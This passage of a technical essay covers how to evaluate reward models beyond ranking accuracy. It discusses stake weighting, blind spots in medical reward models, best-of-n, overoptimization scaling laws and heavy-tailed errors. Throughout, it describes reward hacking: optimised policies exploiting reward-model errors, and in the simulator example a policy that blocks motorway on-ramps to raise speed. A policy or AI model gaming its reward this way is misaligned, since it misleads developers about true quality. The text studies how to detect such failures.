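Stake-weighted accuracy is the share of the total stake, here 298, that lies in correctly ordered pairs. It also determines how useful a reward model is for choosing between the two responses in each pair. A random choice loses half of the total stake on average, so

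recovery in best-of-2 = 2 × stake-weighted accuracy − 1

The reward model with 90% accuracy recovers 93% of the possible gain over choosing at random. The one with 98% accuracy recovers −34%, because it loses 200, while choosing at random for every pair would lose 149 on average.

### Why most errors are cheap

Such cases should be unusual, because pairs of responses that are close in quality are harder to order than pairs that are far apart, as Landesberg found when a judge compared responses directly. Most errors then occur where choosing the worse response matters little, so counting errors is good enough.

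The argument becomes exact if the true rewards and the scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. In standard units, a response that leads by s in score leads by ρ × s in true reward on average. The stake in correctly ordered pairs minus the stake in misordered pairs is therefore ρ times the total stake, which gives

stake-weighted accuracy = (1 + ρ)/2

| Accuracy | Stake-weighted accuracy | Average stake of a misordered pair, relative to all pairs |
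|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.4% | 69% |
| 80% | 90.5% | 48% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 24% |

In this model, both measures depend only on ρ, so they rank reward models identically and the weights add nothing.

A wrong dose can be hard to spot because it can be a single digit in a long and otherwise excellent answer. This weakens the defence, which depends on differences being easy to see when the stakes are high.

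### Blind spots

A reward model that ignores some quality errs at least as often when a lot depends on that quality as when little does. A bias towards confident or long answers does similar damage when the dangerous answer is the more confident or longer one. If the annotators share the bias, the test can't detect it, because their labels contain the same mistakes and the reward model scores well by matching them.

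Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, looked for blind spots in medical reasoning. They tested process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the whole response. Language models inserted errors of 14 types into correct chains, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. A reward model that the researchers trained on this kind of data scored 86.6% on their overall measure, which balances finding wrong steps against accepting right ones. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. But the trained model's detection rate varied widely by type of error:

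| Type of error | Erroneous steps detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 97.5% |
| Alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The researchers also trained versions with and without examples of missed safety checks, using equal amounts of data. Including those examples raised detection of missed safety checks by 20.2 percentage points but the overall score by only 0.57. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen little reason to collect them.

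This breakdown groups errors by type, not severity. Zheng and colleagues graded severity by fixed rules, but 97.3% of the flawed chains in the test fell in the top two of four grades, so the grades barely distinguish between them. On a subset of 700 examples with low severity scores and unchanged final answers, eight of nine leading general-purpose models scored lower than on the full test, by 1.5 points on average. Mild errors therefore seem somewhat harder to find, which favours the defence of accuracy.

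The trained model also wasn't a good selector, despite its high overall score. When it picked one of 64 chains of reasoning by itself, it did worse than a majority vote among the chains' answers in five of six settings.

Ranking accuracy can also hide serious errors on rare prompts, because it counts every pair equally. If 1% of a test's pairs involve dangerous advice, a reward model that misorders all of them loses one percentage point of accuracy, the same as if it had misordered that many pairs about punctuation.

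*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) reports a small test outside reward modelling, using models that choose which questions to ask in a medical dialogue. Two training objectives that ignored severity gave accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%, but the slightly more accurate model did worse on the paper's measure of high-severity errors (0.069 against 0.0645). Weighting diagnostic errors by severity lowered that measure to 0.0435. It also gave the highest accuracy, 93.1%, so choosing by accuracy alone would have led to the same model. Each objective was trained only once, and the difference between 91.1% and 91.3% is too small to trust.

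### Responses that the test set lacks

A reward model can rank ordinary responses almost perfectly and still ruin a policy trained on it. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular very bad response to a prompt once in a thousand samples. The reward model ranks everything else correctly but puts this response above all the others. The bad response appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so accuracy is 99.8%. A test with 500 random pairs has a 37% chance of not including the bad response.

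Best-of-n, however, returns the bad response whenever it is among the n samples:

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns the bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

RLHF with a KL penalty can also make a rare bad response common. If the reward model scores a bad response 6.9β above every other response, where β is the penalty coefficient, its probability rises from one in a thousand under the reference policy to about one half under the optimal policy. Without a penalty, the optimal policy gives that response every time.

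Low test error limits regret less as the policy moves further from the test distribution. Best-of-n sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so the danger stays small when n is small. Unrestricted training has no such limit. At any accuracy below 100%, the misordered pairs could all involve one rare response that training then makes common.

### What optimisation finds

That example includes an overrated response by assumption. Real training steers the policy toward such responses, because it raises the probability of whatever scores highest.

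In their classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a policy against each one. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept rising.

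With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

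Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward, because such noise slows the rise but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

The researchers also found that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs tended to hold up about equally well in best-of-1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. They call this weak evidence, but it suggests that ordinary test pairs are informative when reward models come from one family. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

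The same pattern appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

How much optimisation a reward model can bear depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

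gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know the rewards or the future prompts. More optimisation can help until K passes the logarithm, after which only more data can. Even if every response were relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

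In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers measured the highest gold score that each trained reward model could reach with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Both fit much better than √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). The peak still grew slowly when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

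True reward never falls in the constructions that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable. Their ideal reward model scores each response at its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. A policy's average score then equals its average true reward in expectation, however strongly training optimises the score. This property is cardinal, because squaring positive scores would keep their order but break the equality. In practice, reward models lack this property on unfamiliar responses, which are the ones that optimisation reaches.

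### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy near familiar responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the scores have a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose that a policy behaves as before, except that it gives responses with scores above t with probability 10/t. This raises its average score by about 10 or more. What it costs in KL divergence depends on how rare such scores were at the start:

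| t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence if the starting probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in score with almost no divergence by giving responses with more extreme scores, but less often. In the last row, 99.999% of the time it answers as it did before, so its average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward of the extreme responses is extraordinarily high or low.

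Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of the true reward and an error. They prove results for training with a KL penalty and for a simpler process that accepts any response above a cutoff:

| Case | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, heavy-tailed score | The score has a finite average and depends only on the finished text; the true reward has a light tail | Some policies have an unlimited average score, a divergence near zero and a true reward no better than at the start |
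| KL penalty, light tails | Error and true reward are independent; both have light tails; the true reward has no upper limit | The optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero |
| Cutoff, heavy-tailed error | Error and true reward are independent; the error's tail is much heavier than the true reward's | As the cutoff rises, the average true reward returns to its starting level |
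| Cutoff, light-tailed error | Error and true reward are independent; the error's tail is thinner than any exponential; the true reward has no upper limit | As the cutoff rises, the average true reward grows without limit |

The result for heavy-tailed scores needs no independence, but it shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

An increasing transformation can give the scores a heavy tail without changing their order, so accuracy can't detect the danger. For example, normally distributed scores have a light tail, but their exponentials have a heavy one.

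The researchers used the larger of two open reward models to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the smaller to score random strings of tokens. They found no sign of heavy tails in either set of scores, though the larger model gave an ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

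Light-tailed errors alone don't make a reward model safe. If the errors were also independent of the true reward, the proof would rule out the falls that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are related. In one of their examples, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it includes a random error that averages zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors, so stricter selection can't raise the average true reward above 1.

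Limiting scores at both ends would remove the heavy tail. But if the real stakes are heavy-tailed, it would also remove information about how much extreme outcomes differ. For instance, a trading system would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one if both scored at the lower limit.

### Correlation on ordinary responses

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a form of agreement that a tester can measure: the correlation r between scores and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour. They call a reward "hackable" if optimising it gives a policy with less true reward than the starting policy.

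In one example, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. Under normal driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway traffic flowing freely and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Their theorem bounds how much true reward a policy gains, with each gain measured in standard deviations under the starting policy:

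gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² divergence is the average of p/q − 1 over the new policy's responses, where p and q are a response's probabilities under the new and the starting policy. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy favours responses that were rare under the starting policy. The theorem requires a positive correlation and a new policy that gives only responses the starting policy could have given. It makes no assumption about the shape of the errors.

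The guarantee runs out quickly when applied to best-of-n. Suppose r is 0.8 and the scores are normally distributed. If the true rewards are jointly normal with the scores, accuracy is about 80% and the true gain is 0.8 times the gain in score.

| n | Gain in score | True gain if jointly normal | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
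| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | None (−2.13) |

The correlation measured beforehand guarantees an improvement at n = 4, but at n = 100 it is compatible with either a large gain or a large loss, and the test does not show which to expect.

In their RLHF experiment, a smaller reward model supplied the scores and a larger one the ground truth:

| Training | Median true reward over five runs |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
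| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, training destroyed much of the policy's value, even though the scores and true rewards had correlated at the start. The KL and χ² penalties each prevented this at their best settings. Laidlaw and colleagues favour χ², but its lead over KL here is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The clearer benefit of χ² is that its results varied less.

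### Setting the stakes

Stake-weighted accuracy addresses costly errors, but someone has to decide how much each pair should count. Whitfill and Slocum used labellers' stated payments, which showed an advantage for cardinal DPO that barely appeared in plain accuracy. Medical benchmarks usually rely on experts or on the benchmark's designers, and their weights differ greatly.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from language models, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Experts judged how severe each harm was, but the researchers chose the multipliers by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That stability isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests language models on cancer treatment, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to endorsing an unsupported therapy. This is a more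 dangerous failure than not spotting missing information, but its weight is only one and a half times as large (0.30 versus 0.20).

The weight of a severe error relative to a mild one can decide which reward model scores better. A model with 30 mild errors scores worse than a model with one severe error if the ratio is 24 to 1, but better if it is 40 to 1.

People who judge the severity of errors should not know which model made them. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), three radiology doctors judged how dangerous a wrong answer to each question would be. They did not see any model's output or how often the models agreed, so the researchers could separate how often the models were wrong from how dangerous those errors would be.

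Language models can rate severity more cheaply, but their ratings are inconsistent. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models rated the harm in medical answers. One member's ratings of social harm averaged 2.08 times the panel's mean, and another's ratings of informational harm averaged 0.40 times the mean. Severity also depended heavily on the questions. The panel flagged 13.4% of one model's answers as critical on a set of clinical cases but 2.9% on a set of research questions.

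A tester can avoid multipliers by reporting errors separately at each level of severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) does this for language models' unsafe answers, using four levels that combine how bad the harm is with how likely it is, and so could show that a new training method made the remaining failures milder. Similar reports for reward models are scarce. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes close by testing whether reward models can tell a more severe safety violation from a less severe one. But it reports pairwise accuracy, which counts confusing the most and least severe levels the same as confusing adjacent ones.

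### Looking for costly errors

Measuring accuracy by gap size is a simple way to check whether errors fall where little is at stake. Suppose a test has equal numbers of pairs with stakes of 1, 5 and 20, and two reward models are both 90% accurate overall.

| Accuracy at stake 1 | At stake 5 | At stake 20 | Stake-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

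If errors are as common on large gaps as on small ones, as in the second row, they probably come from a blind spot, and more of them may turn up on other prompts. This check needs only a rough grouping of the pairs, so labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can stand in for exact stakes.

A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts can reveal errors that its average score hides. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, these lowest scores predicted users' votes better than typical scores did. But the lowest of several noisy scores underestimates, on average, the model's true accuracy in that category. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten categories and the test has 100 pairs per category, its lowest score will average about 85%. Testers should collect more pairs in the weakest category before concluding that the weakness is real.

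Severe cases are usually too rare to study by random sampling. If one pair in 1,000 is severe, a tester would need about 300,000 random pairs to get 300 severe ones, so it is better to search for severe pairs or write them. If a reward model orders all 300 correctly, its true error rate on severe pairs could still be near 1% at the usual 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% error rate has a 4.9% chance of making no errors in 300 pairs. With one error, the upper limit rises to 1.6%, and with two, to 2.1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 severe pairs without an error.

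Whether misordering 1% of pairs is acceptable depends on the stake, which is the loss from misordering a pair. If every pair has a stake of 100, misordering 1% of them produces the same average loss over all pairs as misordering every pair at a stake of 1.

Comparing two reward models takes even more data. Reliably distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate requires about 2,300 severe pairs for each model. All these figures assume that the pairs are independent. Three hundred variations on ten prompts provide far less information than 300 independent pairs, because a reward model that fails on one variation will probably fail on others of the same prompt.

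Deliberate sampling tests only for failures that the tester thinks of, and optimisation may produce others. To look for these, a tester can draw thousands of responses from the policy and have people judge the few with the highest scores. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand was bad, 500 random pairs could easily include no bad response, but one would almost certainly top a list of 5,000 scored responses.

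The test should also be updated as the policy trains, since training changes which responses are common. Gao and colleagues recommend periodically collecting new human labels and training a new reward model on them. If their formula holds in every round, covering the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the final true reward. They expect this to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

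### What the weights cost

Weighting by stake makes results noisier, because a few pairs can dominate the total. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative:

effective number of pairs = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If a test has 98 pairs at a stake of 1 and two at a stake of 100, its effective sample size is the squared sum of the stakes divided by the sum of their squares, or 298²/20,098 = 4.4 pairs. If a reward model has a 90% chance of ordering each pair correctly, its unweighted accuracy on the 100 pairs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Its stake-weighted accuracy has a standard error of 14 points, and a single mistake on a high-stake pair lowers it by 34 points. A wrong label on a high-stake pair that the model orders correctly lowers it by the same amount.

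Adding severe pairs helps more than adding ordinary ones. With 100 pairs at each level of stakes, the effective number of pairs rises to 102. The tester then has to reweight the results to match how often severe pairs arise in use, or the test will overstate their importance.

Capping the largest weights also reduces the noise, but it understates the errors that the weights were meant to expose. It is more transparent to report ordinary accuracy alongside the number of severe pairs tested and the number misordered. The developer then doesn't have to choose a disputed ratio between mild and severe errors unless one reward model makes fewer severe errors and the other makes fewer mild ones.
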